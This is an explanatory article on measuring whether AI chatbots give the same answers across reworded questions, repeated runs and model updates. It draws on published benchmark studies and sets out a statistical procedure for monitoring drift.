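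For a single question, the number of runs decides how rare an alternative answer the test can detect. If a second answer appears in 10% of runs, five runs will all give the usual answer with probability $0.9^5$, or 0.59. More often than not, the tester would call the question stable. To see an answer of frequency $q$ at least once with 95% probability takes

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

runs, which is roughly 3 divided by $q$.

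| Frequency of the second answer | Chance that five runs all agree | Runs needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.17 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 299 |

Five identical answers rule out very little. A second answer that appears in 45% of runs still has a 5% chance of not appearing in any of five runs. This calculation assumes independent runs of one wording, so 29 runs of the original question cannot detect an answer that the model gives only when the question is worded differently.

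A test that averages over many questions needs far fewer runs of each. Two runs per wording, the minimum for separating the effect of wording from chance, give an agreement rate that is correct on average because chance errors on different questions cancel out. This doesn't apply to ambiguity or to pass^k over many runs, which depend directly on the number of attempts.

Beyond that minimum, extra runs usually help less than extra questions. Messing's planning formula shows why. In a simplified form, for one model and no judge, the variance of the average score on $N$ questions, with $V$ versions of the instructions around each question and $R$ runs of each combination, is

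$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{version}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{version}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

More runs reduce only the last term, which is often small already. On MMLU, a plan that sent every request three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used results from a small pilot to shift the budget towards more questions and versions.

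*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) puts a price on the choice, using 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the uncertainty of the median model's score by only 14%. The best number of runs per problem depends on what a new problem costs:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{problem}}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new problem}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

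The ratio of variances was 0.34 for the median model. If a new problem costs no more than a run, the formula gives 0.6 runs per problem, so one run is best. If writing and checking a problem costs 100 times as much as a run, the formula gives about six. Paraphrases checked by people are also expensive, so there is good reason to use each more than once.

The follow-up by Faghih and colleagues shows that a test meant only to compare wordings can need no more requests than an ordinary benchmark run. They kept the number of requests the same by asking half the questions, each in two wordings. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, the results were reliably within five points of the full-data figures for average accuracy and for success on both wordings. But when they asked a third of the questions in three wordings each, success on all three was that close for only 30% of models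 on MMLU and 6% on a test of whether models call software tools correctly.

A tester with 3,000 requests might use 200 questions, five checked wordings of each and three runs of every wording. That is enough to estimate the agreement rate and to separate the effect of wording from chance variation across the whole set, but 15 answers per question are too few to show that the answer to any one question is stable. If an organisation plans to rely on particular answers, such as the maximum dose of a medicine, it should send those questions another 30 to 60 times in the wordings its users are likely to choose.

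## What tests of reworded and repeated questions have found

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues released ParaRel, a set of factual fill-in-the-blank queries, each worded in several ways. They found that language models of the time often gave different answers when the wording changed. Those models only had to supply a missing word, whereas today's chatbots answer questions in free text.

Newer models also change their answers when the wording changes. Reported rates range from a few percent to more than half of all questions, largely because researchers count different things. Some count every change of label, including a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know". Others count only switches between right and wrong, and some mark a question as unstable if one answer in twenty differs.

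### Rewording questions that models answer in free text

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Average accuracy across the paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. Results on individual questions varied much more. The majority label across paraphrases differed from the original label on up to 23% of questions (the mismatch rate), and the paraphrases received at least two different labels on up to 47% of questions.

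A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small Alibaba model, got 16.9% of 385 TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording, and also 16.9% when each question was scored by its most common label (right, wrong or no answer) across paraphrases. The published percentages correspond to 65 right answers each time, but 22 of the original 65 were no longer right across paraphrases, and 22 other questions became right. On another 45 questions, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer. In total, the label changed on 89 questions, or 23%.

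The figure of 47% is probably too low. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but it got every wording right on only 70.0% of them. It must therefore have been right in one wording and wrong in another on at least 24% of the problems, but the paper reports conflicting labels on 15%.

SimpleQA is the closest of the four sets to a pure test of recall. All figures in the table below are percentages of questions. The last column is calculated from the flip rates in both directions and counts only changes to or from a right answer.

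| Model | Right in original wording | Right by majority of paraphrases | Right in every wording | Label changed | Changed to or from right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 19.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 2.1 |
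| Llama-3 8B | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 20.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |

Most of GPT-4.1's label changes affected correctness. Its answers went from correct to not correct on 45 questions and the other way on 46. Among the weaker models, nearly all the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen-3 1.7B's label changed on 224 questions, but only 11 of those changes were to or from a correct answer. Saying only that a model "changes its answer on a fifth of questions" would therefore be misleading.

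When a model switches between a wrong answer and no answer, the change still matters to the person asking, who is prompted to look elsewhere by "I don't know" but not by a confident error. The benchmark's original wording seems to draw more guesses from some models. GPT-4o declined to answer 56% of the questions in their original wording, but 66% when each question was classified by the majority label across its paraphrases. For GPT-3.5, theorresponding figures were 54% and 67%.

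GPT-4.1-mini had the fewest label changes of the four OpenAI models, at 7% of questions. It answered 80% of the questions wrongly in their original wording and declined 4%. Because different wrong answers share one label, its answers may have changed more often than its labels did.

The "right in every wording" column is the strictest test of whether a user could rely on a model's knowledge. Under that test, GPT-4.1 kept about two thirds of its right answers, and GPT-4o kept fewer than two in five. On TruthfulQA, where the models started with much higher scores, GPT-4.1's score fell from 76.3% to 58.5%.

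#### Larger models and reasoning

Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen-3, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. Averaged over all four sets of questions, larger models were more stable, and reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency.

On SimpleQA, however, the mismatch rate rose with reasoning for four of the six model sizes, including from 15.0% to 20.5% for the largest, and fell for the other two. On TruthfulQA, it fell for all six. A plausible explanation is that a model can use reasoning to reject a popular misconception but can't work out an obscure date or name that it never learned. The judges agreed on fewer of the reasoning models' answers, so the results with and without reasoning cover somewhat different questions.

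OpenAI's successive models became less dependent on wording, with the flip rate on SimpleQA falling from 41.5% for GPT-3.5 to 31.9% for GPT-4o and 11.3% for GPT-4.1. The newest proprietary models in the study, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, date from 2025. Models from late 2026 may well do better still, but these figures cannot establish that.

### How much of the change is due to wording

All 13 models had lower average accuracy on paraphrased GSM8K questions than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If rewording only changed scores at random, some models should have improved, so something must have made the paraphrases harder or worse.

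Faulty paraphrases could account for the whole drop in accuracy. When people checked the GSM8K paraphrases, they disagreed with the automatic filter on 7.6% of pairs. If 7.6% of the paraphrases had changed the problem, a model that solves 94% of the originals could lose up to seven points even if rewording alone had no effect on it. The majority label results also fit this explanation, because a majority discounts a few bad wordings. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 94.0% on the originals, 89.7% on the average paraphrase and 93.6% by majority. But a few valid but difficult wordings would produce the same pattern, so these figures can't show which explanation is right. On TruthfulQA, where people agreed with the filter on 98% of pairs, eight models lost accuracy on the average paraphrase and five gained.

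Models may also have memorised the original questions. The text of popular public benchmarks can end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions from MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice test, lowered accuracy across six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models' performance depends partly on familiar wording. It also estimates that at least 13.8% of MMLU questions are contaminated.

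Memorising benchmark questions can explain why a model loses correct answers when the questions are reworded, but not why it gains them. Faghih and colleagues make this point about their own results, in which models often answered a paraphrase correctly after getting the original wrong. GPT-4.1's 45 losses and 46 gains on SimpleQA are therefore hard to attribute to memorisation. The 7-point fall on MMLU is easier to attribute to it, but faulty rewordings would also lower accuracy.

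Chance is harder to rule out because the 13-model study sent each wording only once. In the follow-up by Faghih and colleagues, repeating a question without rewording it changed the correctness of up to 2.3% of GSM8K answers, so the GSM8K mismatch rates of about 3% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini may be largely due to chance.

GPT-4.1 switched to or from a right answer on 9% of SimpleQA questions, which leaves much more room for a real effect of rewording. But obscure facts may produce more near-ties between candidate answers than school arithmetic does, so repetition alone could also cause more switching. The follow-up gives better evidence because it included repeats, and rewording still had a larger effect than repetition in nearly every comparison.

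### Shuffling the options in a medical test

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of judging free text, and they show an even sharper contrast between stable average accuracy and changes in individual answers. Ganesh and colleagues ran 16 open models on eight sets of questions. For one set, the medical exam questions in Med-HALT, they kept each question's wording the same and presented the answer options in 20 different orders. For the largest model from each of the six families, the table gives the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 20 orders and its ambiguity, the share of questions on which it chose at least two different answers.

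| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 0.42 points | 61% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 28.5% | 0.62 points | 56% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 29.0% | 0.43 points | 52% |
| Pythia-12B | 28.2% | 0.39 points | 50% |
| OPT-30B | 28.3% | 0.42 points | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 0.23 points | 31% |

Accuracy varied by less than half a point for every model except Bloom, yet five of the six models changed their answers on at least half the questions. The exception, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored almost the same as Llama-2-13B-Chat but changed its answer on about half as many questions. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their answers depend on presentation.

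These figures reflect guessing more than medical knowledge. Random choice among five options gives 20% accuracy, and none of the models scored much above 35%. A program that always picked the first option would also be about 20% accurate, but its ambiguity over 20 shuffles would be close to 100%, because its answer would change whenever a different option came first. Ganesh and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly switched between different numbers. That is worrying for anyone who wants a dose or a threshold from such a model, but none of the models tested is recent.

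The type of variation also differed between sets. On TruthfulQA, Ganesh and colleagues changed only the order of six example questions and answers placed before the real question, using 50 different orders. The same six models changed their answers on 17% to 23% of questions. On Wiki-FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used ten automatic paraphrases, and the models changed their answers on 37% to 47% of questions. Only Wiki-FACTOR, of the three sets, involved rewording, and nobody checked whether the paraphrases kept their meaning. The sets also used different numbers of variants, which alone makes it unsafe to rank them by ambiguity.

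In all three sets, some of the answers that a benchmark counts as correct are right only under the arrangement its designers happened to choose. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was typically 25% to 30%, but Ganesh and colleagues reported that models answered 15% to 20% of questions both correctly and consistently.

### Whether rigid scoring creates the instability

Early studies of prompt wording reported large effects. Sclar and colleagues, cited by Faghih and colleagues, found that changing only the formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers.

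They object to two common methods of scoring answers. In likelihood scoring, the model doesn't write an answer; the software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. This can go wrong when the template asks for a particular form of reply. One template in the study asks for an answer beginning "I have chosen option", so a model that follows the instruction would give most of its probability to the word "I", and the software would compare the options using only the little that is left. The other method is rigid text matching. One common rule measures shared words, so the answer "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the key has "50 years".

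Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge model on seven language models, six sets of questions and 12 templates. The contrast was largest for Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points under likelihood scoring and 0.5 percentage points when a judge model read its written answers.

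Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues calculated how similar the resulting rankings were, on a scale where 1 means the same order. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 with likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the choice of template still affected which model ranked higher.

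Other checks support the diagnosis that rigid scoring rules are the problem. On mathematics problems, where the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, rules and judge gave almost equally stable rankings, so a well-made rule can do as well as a judge. Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini made little difference on ARC-Challenge. Using a judge also helped with older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, which means that the rigid scorer had been marking many correct answers wrong.

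So when accuracy varies widely between templates, a tester should first suspect the scoring. Hua and colleagues' data do not support their stronger conclusion that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct.

#### What the human labels show

To check the judge, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each set using all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues counted the questions for which the answers were all correct or all incorrect.

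| Question set | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues call the rate of perfect agreement "notably high", but on the remaining 27% of questions, the model was right under one template and wrong under another. People graded these answers, so rigid scoring cannot be the cause. Grader error may explain part of the inconsistency on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, where the graders often disagreed with one another, but it can hardly explain the 14% on ARC-Challenge, where they agreed almost perfectly.

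The templates also changed only the text around each question. For SimpleQA, they added a line such as "Put your analytical lens on and dive into the inquiry below" before the original question. On the multiple-choice sets, they changed the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. The study therefore did not test the effect of rewording the question itself, which may well change answers more often.

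Each set had only 50 questions, so the individual rates are rough estimates. On SimpleQA, correctness changed on 6 of the 50 questions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 24%.

#### Why a steady average can coexist with changing answers

The 73% and the tiny standard deviations describe the same behaviour. The percentage requires 12 matching results, so one odd answer is enough to make a question count as unstable. To see how often any two templates disagree, we can use Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that Hua and colleagues also report. If $\kappa$ is its value and $p$ the overall share of right answers, the probability that two randomly chosen templates give different correctness on a question is

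$$d = 2p(1-p)(1-\kappa)$$

For the six sets combined, $\kappa$ is 0.81. Since $2p(1-p)$ is at most 0.5, $d$ is at most about 0.09. Two templates therefore disagree on at most about 9% of the questions, even though the answers to 27% of the questions change somewhere among the 12 templates.

For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, $\kappa$ is 0.77 and accuracy is about 90%, which gives a $d$ of about 0.042. Now suppose that the changes on different questions are independent. A question that a model gets right with probability $p_i$ has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is half the probability that two templates disagree on it. The standard deviation of accuracy over $N$ questions is then

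$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 questions, roughly the size of ARC-Challenge, the expected standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.042/2000}$, or about 0.0046. Hua and colleagues measured 0.0046 with one judge and 0.0048 with the other. A sample of 50 questions is too small to expect such a close match, but the calculation shows that if a model's correctness changes on 4% of questions between any two templates, its accuracy should have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

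The formula also shows that average accuracy can be stable even when individual answers are not. If a coin toss decided whether each of 1,000 answers was correct, $d$ would be 0.5, but the standard deviation of accuracy would be only 1.6 points, because gains and losses on individual questions almost cancel out when there are many questions. The average moves a lot only when a change of wording shifts the results on many questions in the same direction, for example when a scorer fails on a particular template.

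Which figure to use depends on the decision. Someone who asks a question once and wonders whether a colleague's instructions would have changed the answer needs the rate at which answers change between two templates. An organisation whose users will phrase a question in dozens of ways needs the share of questions whose answers change anywhere in the set of templates.

#### Which results the objection weakens

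Ganesh and colleagues chose answers by likelihood, a scoring method that Hua and colleagues criticise. The artefact that Hua and colleagues found produces large swings in accuracy, and the Med-HALT results show none. This is somewhat reassuring, because all 20 versions of a question had the same format and differed only in the order of the options. But likelihood scoring could still pick up a preference for a letter or a position that is too weak to decide the model's written answer. Researchers could test this by letting the models write their answers and having people or a judge read them. Until then, the high ambiguity on Med-HALT is firm evidence about likelihood-scored answers but weaker evidence about what a user would have read.

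The objection about rigid matching does not apply to the factual results of Faghih and colleagues. They changed the wording of the question itself, the models answered in free text, and a panel of judge models graded the answers for meaning. Errors by the judges could still have made some answers appear to change when they had not.

### Repeating the same question

Cicek and colleagues (2025) submitted 719 research hypotheses ten times each with an identical prompt and found the answers consistent about 73% of the time.

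If 73% is the share of hypotheses on which all ten answers matched, then single runs gave the model's usual answer more than 73% of the time. For example, a model that departs from its usual answer in only 3% of runs will give ten matching answers about 74% of the time.

Consistency on true-or-false questions is also a poor guide to knowledge. A program that always answered "true" would be perfectly consistent, and if the research had supported 80% of the hypotheses, it would score 80% without reading any of them. To interpret a result on such a set, a reader needs separate accuracy figures for the supported and unsupported hypotheses.

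#### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released the largest recent test of repetition, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), on November 24, 2026. It was designed to find out how reliably models do things that most people find easy. The test gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, some with images, in families of four. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

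Each family of questions in Humanity's First Exam has an original prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The correct answers can therefore differ within a family, so the variants aren't strictly paraphrases. The main measure, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in each of four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

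The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass^4. On the family measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

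Much of the drop comes from requiring 16 right answers in a row. If Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on each answer, it would pass a family with probability $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%, but it passed 92.4%. For the top five models, the same calculation gives between 52% and 72%, against a measured average of 85.8%. The models' errors therefore cluster in a small number of families, and the models are right nearly every time on most of the others. Looking for the particular questions that cause trouble is a better way to find a model's unstable answers than relying on its general error rate, which hides how much the risk varies between questions.

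A single mistake can lower a score sharply under this measure. The testers ran each prompt six times. If they used the standard estimate of pass^4, a prompt with five right answers out of six scores 5/15, or one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs avoid the mistake. If the other three prompts in its family were answered correctly every time, the family would also score one third, even though 23 of its 24 answers were right.

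The testers picked prompts that models had failed, so the results don't describe everyday questions in general. A prompt could become the seed of a family only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four runs. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable by ordinary people, and a leading model's failure on it had to be surprising. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a public competition now offers $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that defeat leading models, so any tasks later added from it will be selected in the same way.

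People also get some of the prompts wrong. Faisal notes that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the testers kept only seed prompts that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. The top models scored higher than the raters on a single try, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because the models also answered the variants.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. The family score combines the effects of repeating a prompt and changing it, so it does not measure how often a model would contradict itself on an identical request.

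Very little of the exam tests factual recall. Its selection rules required prompts that people could solve by common sense or perception, without specialist knowledge, which excludes most questions like "Which city hosted the 1904 Olympics?" A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model will name the same city every time, and a low score may reflect trouble with pictures. The SimpleQA results of Faghih and colleagues do cover recall, but the most recent models tested are proprietary ones from 2025, while the exam includes models from late 2026. Neither source gives a rate that applies to the factual answers of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so a user who needs one would have to measure it on their own questions.

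## Checking whether answers change over weeks and model updates

A measured rate of instability applies only to the service as it was on the test dates. The company can later change the service without renaming it, so a user who enters the same prompt in March and in June may be using two different systems.

### What can change behind the same words

The most obvious change is when a company puts a new model behind an existing name, as OpenAI did with "chat-latest" in November 2026. People who use a programming interface can often avoid this by requesting a fixed, dated release, called a pinned version, for as long as the company offers it.

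Chat apps and other products also put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the user's question. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to limit most final responses to 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

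Two other changes had already affected the tool that spring. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works, and restored the old default on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Users complained about coding, but a new instruction, a lower default or lost context could change factual answers too. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's programming interface, so a tester who sent questions only through that interface would have missed them.

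A pinned version does not protect against faults in the software that runs the model. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's admission that three infrastructure bugs "intermittently degraded Claude's response quality" between August and early September 2025. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Two users who sent the same question in that hour could therefore have received answers of different quality.

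Search results change as people publish new pages. In a 2026 trial, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that chatbots corrected some wrong answers after fact checks appeared online. Many chat apps also store details from a user's earlier conversations and add them to new ones.

| What can change | Can a user see it? | Can a user hold it constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the name | Sometimes, in release notes | Yes, with a pinned version, where the company offers one |
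| Hidden instructions and default settings | Rarely in a chat app | Largely, through a programming interface |
| Serving software and its faults | Only if the company reports them | No |
| Search results | Partly, from the links in the answer | Yes, by turning search off where possible |
| Stored personal context | Usually, in the account settings | Yes, by turning memory off or using a new account |

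A test that holds everything constant measures a product that few people use. OpenAI objected to Full Fact's trial for this reason, arguing that tests through its programming interface differ from what people see in ChatGPT. A tester who wants to know what the public reads should test the app with its normal settings and accept that the cause of a change may be hard to find.

### Drift and failure to update

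An answer that stays the same can become wrong when the facts change. *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (Reuters Institute, 2024) recorded a chatbot giving an old threshold for political donations before the election, after the government had raised it. This failure to update is the reverse of drift, and a test that rewards only consistency would give the chatbot a perfect score for repeating the old figure.

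Full Fact's public benchmark scores timeliness and consistency separately. Timeliness covers whether an answer is current and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), Full Fact staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. The annotators also assessed factuality, transparency and civic responsibility.

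The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. According to Full Fact, however, they repeatedly presented old policies or figures as current. Several also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. For these questions, outdated or incomplete answers seem to have been more common than changing ones.

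A chatbot can answer a question wrongly one day and correctly the next even if the service hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a constant 10% chance of answering a question wrongly. If someone asks it once a day for 70 days, it will make about seven errors, and about six of them will be followed by a correct answer the next day.

The timing of the errors is more informative than their number. If all seven fell within the same two weeks, chance would be a very poor explanation. The probability that seven errors scattered at random over 70 days would all fall in one particular 14-day period is about 3 in a million. The probability that they would all fall in any of the 57 possible 14-day periods is still less than 1 in 6,000.

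The answer key needs dates so that testers can distinguish drift from a failure to update. For a donation threshold, it should list the old figure, the new figure and the day the rule changed. Testers can then tell a model that keeps giving the old figure from one that alternates between the two, perhaps because it searches the web on some runs and answers from memory on others.

In February 2026, researchers writing for Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gave six chatbots 150 new multiple-choice questions a day for 14 days, all based on that day's BBC News reports. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Because the researchers never repeated a question, the study measured how well the chatbots keep up with the news, but not whether their answers change over time.

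### The 2023 study of ChatGPT and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of drift, and it contains a well-known mistake in measuring it. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, partly by asking them whether numbers were prime. In the original result, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

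These figures cover 500 different numbers, so they don't measure how often GPT-4 changed its answer to the same question within a month. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, mistakenly reported them as the share of times that the model recognised one number, 17077, as prime.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The change in default answer had made it look as if GPT-4 had lost an ability. They considered all four models equally bad at the task.

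Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. Their published breakdown gives GPT-4's accuracy on each kind of number:

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

GPT-4 would have seemed either to get much worse or to improve by 29 points, depending on which numbers a tester had chosen. The balanced test still shows a substantial drop in accuracy, which does not fit the claim that all the versions were equally bad. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites in the range have such a factor, and more than half are even. The March version could apparently recognize many of these easy composites, whereas the June version called nearly every number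 composite.

Most of the loss came from a change in how the model responded to the instruction to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average, but in June it wrote about four, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. The gap between the versions was about 9 points without the instruction and 33 points with it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model's capability and its behaviour: further training can change how a model responds to a prompt without removing what it is able to do. A user who keeps sending the same prompt still gets worse answers.

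The same study included 340 questions from a US medical licensing exam, a task much closer to factual recall. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose slightly, from 54.3% to 54.7%. How much a model's accuracy changes on one task doesn't reliably predict how much it will change on another.

A test of drift should therefore balance questions whose correct answer is yes with questions whose correct answer is no. If it includes "Did St. Louis host the 1904 Olympics?", it should also include "Did Chicago host the 1904 Olympics?", so that a model that starts saying yes to everything gains on one question and loses on the other. Open questions such as "Which city hosted the 1904 Olympics?" are less affected, although a model can still start answering "I don't know" more often. Testers should report the answers as well as the accuracy, because a table of yeses and noes would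 have shown the change in GPT-4 at once.

Grading also has to allow for changes in output format. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that the June version had started adding extra text around its code, which made correct programs fail.

### A procedure for monitoring

The tester starts with a fixed set of questions whose answers are known and stable, and runs it many times for a baseline. On each later date, the tester sends the same questions several times, in new conversations and with the same settings, to both the model name that users rely on and a pinned version. The tester should mix the two sets of requests and send them at different hours, since a fault may affect only some requests or some hours of the day. For each request, the tester should record the full answer, the time, the settings, any version name the service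 returned and any web pages the answer cites.

If a judge model grades the answers, its grading can change over time too. The tester should save the old answers and grade them again together with the new ones, in shuffled order and without dates. Otherwise, the chatbot will seem to have gotten worse if the judge has become stricter.

The pinned version is the control, and comparing it with the current service narrows down the cause of a change:

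| Current service | Pinned version | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Stable | A new model or new settings behind the name |
| Changed | Changed | Shared serving software, search results or the grading |
| Stable | Changed | The servers that run the pinned version |

Companies retire pinned versions, so the tester should run the old and new controls side by side for a few weeks before switching. If a chat app doesn't offer a pinned version, the tester can use a programming interface as a rough control, or report that the answers changed without naming a cause.

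The test must also resemble real use. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's own checks missed the Claude Code problems because staff were using different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the evaluations were too narrow. Anthropic adds that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Stored records helped an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, to investigate. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account does not verify all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms closely match.

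### Is the change larger than chance?

Suppose that a model answers "St. Louis" in 14 of 20 runs one week and in 9 of 20 the next. That looks like a large fall, from 70% to 45%. To check it against chance, assume that nothing changed and that the 23 right answers fell at random among the 40 runs. The probability that exactly $k$ of them land in the first week is

$$P(k) = \binom{23}{k}\binom{17}{20-k}\Big/\binom{40}{20}$$

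The probabilities of 14 or more add up to 0.10. A rise of the same size would have been just as surprising, so the tester doubles this to 0.20. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. Without drift, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one comparison in five, so the result is weak evidence of drift.

It is also weak evidence of stability. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 55. More runs would settle the matter, as these results with the same two percentages show:

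| Runs per week | Right answers | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14, then 9 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 28, then 18 | about 0.04 |
| 60 | 42, then 27 | about 0.01 |

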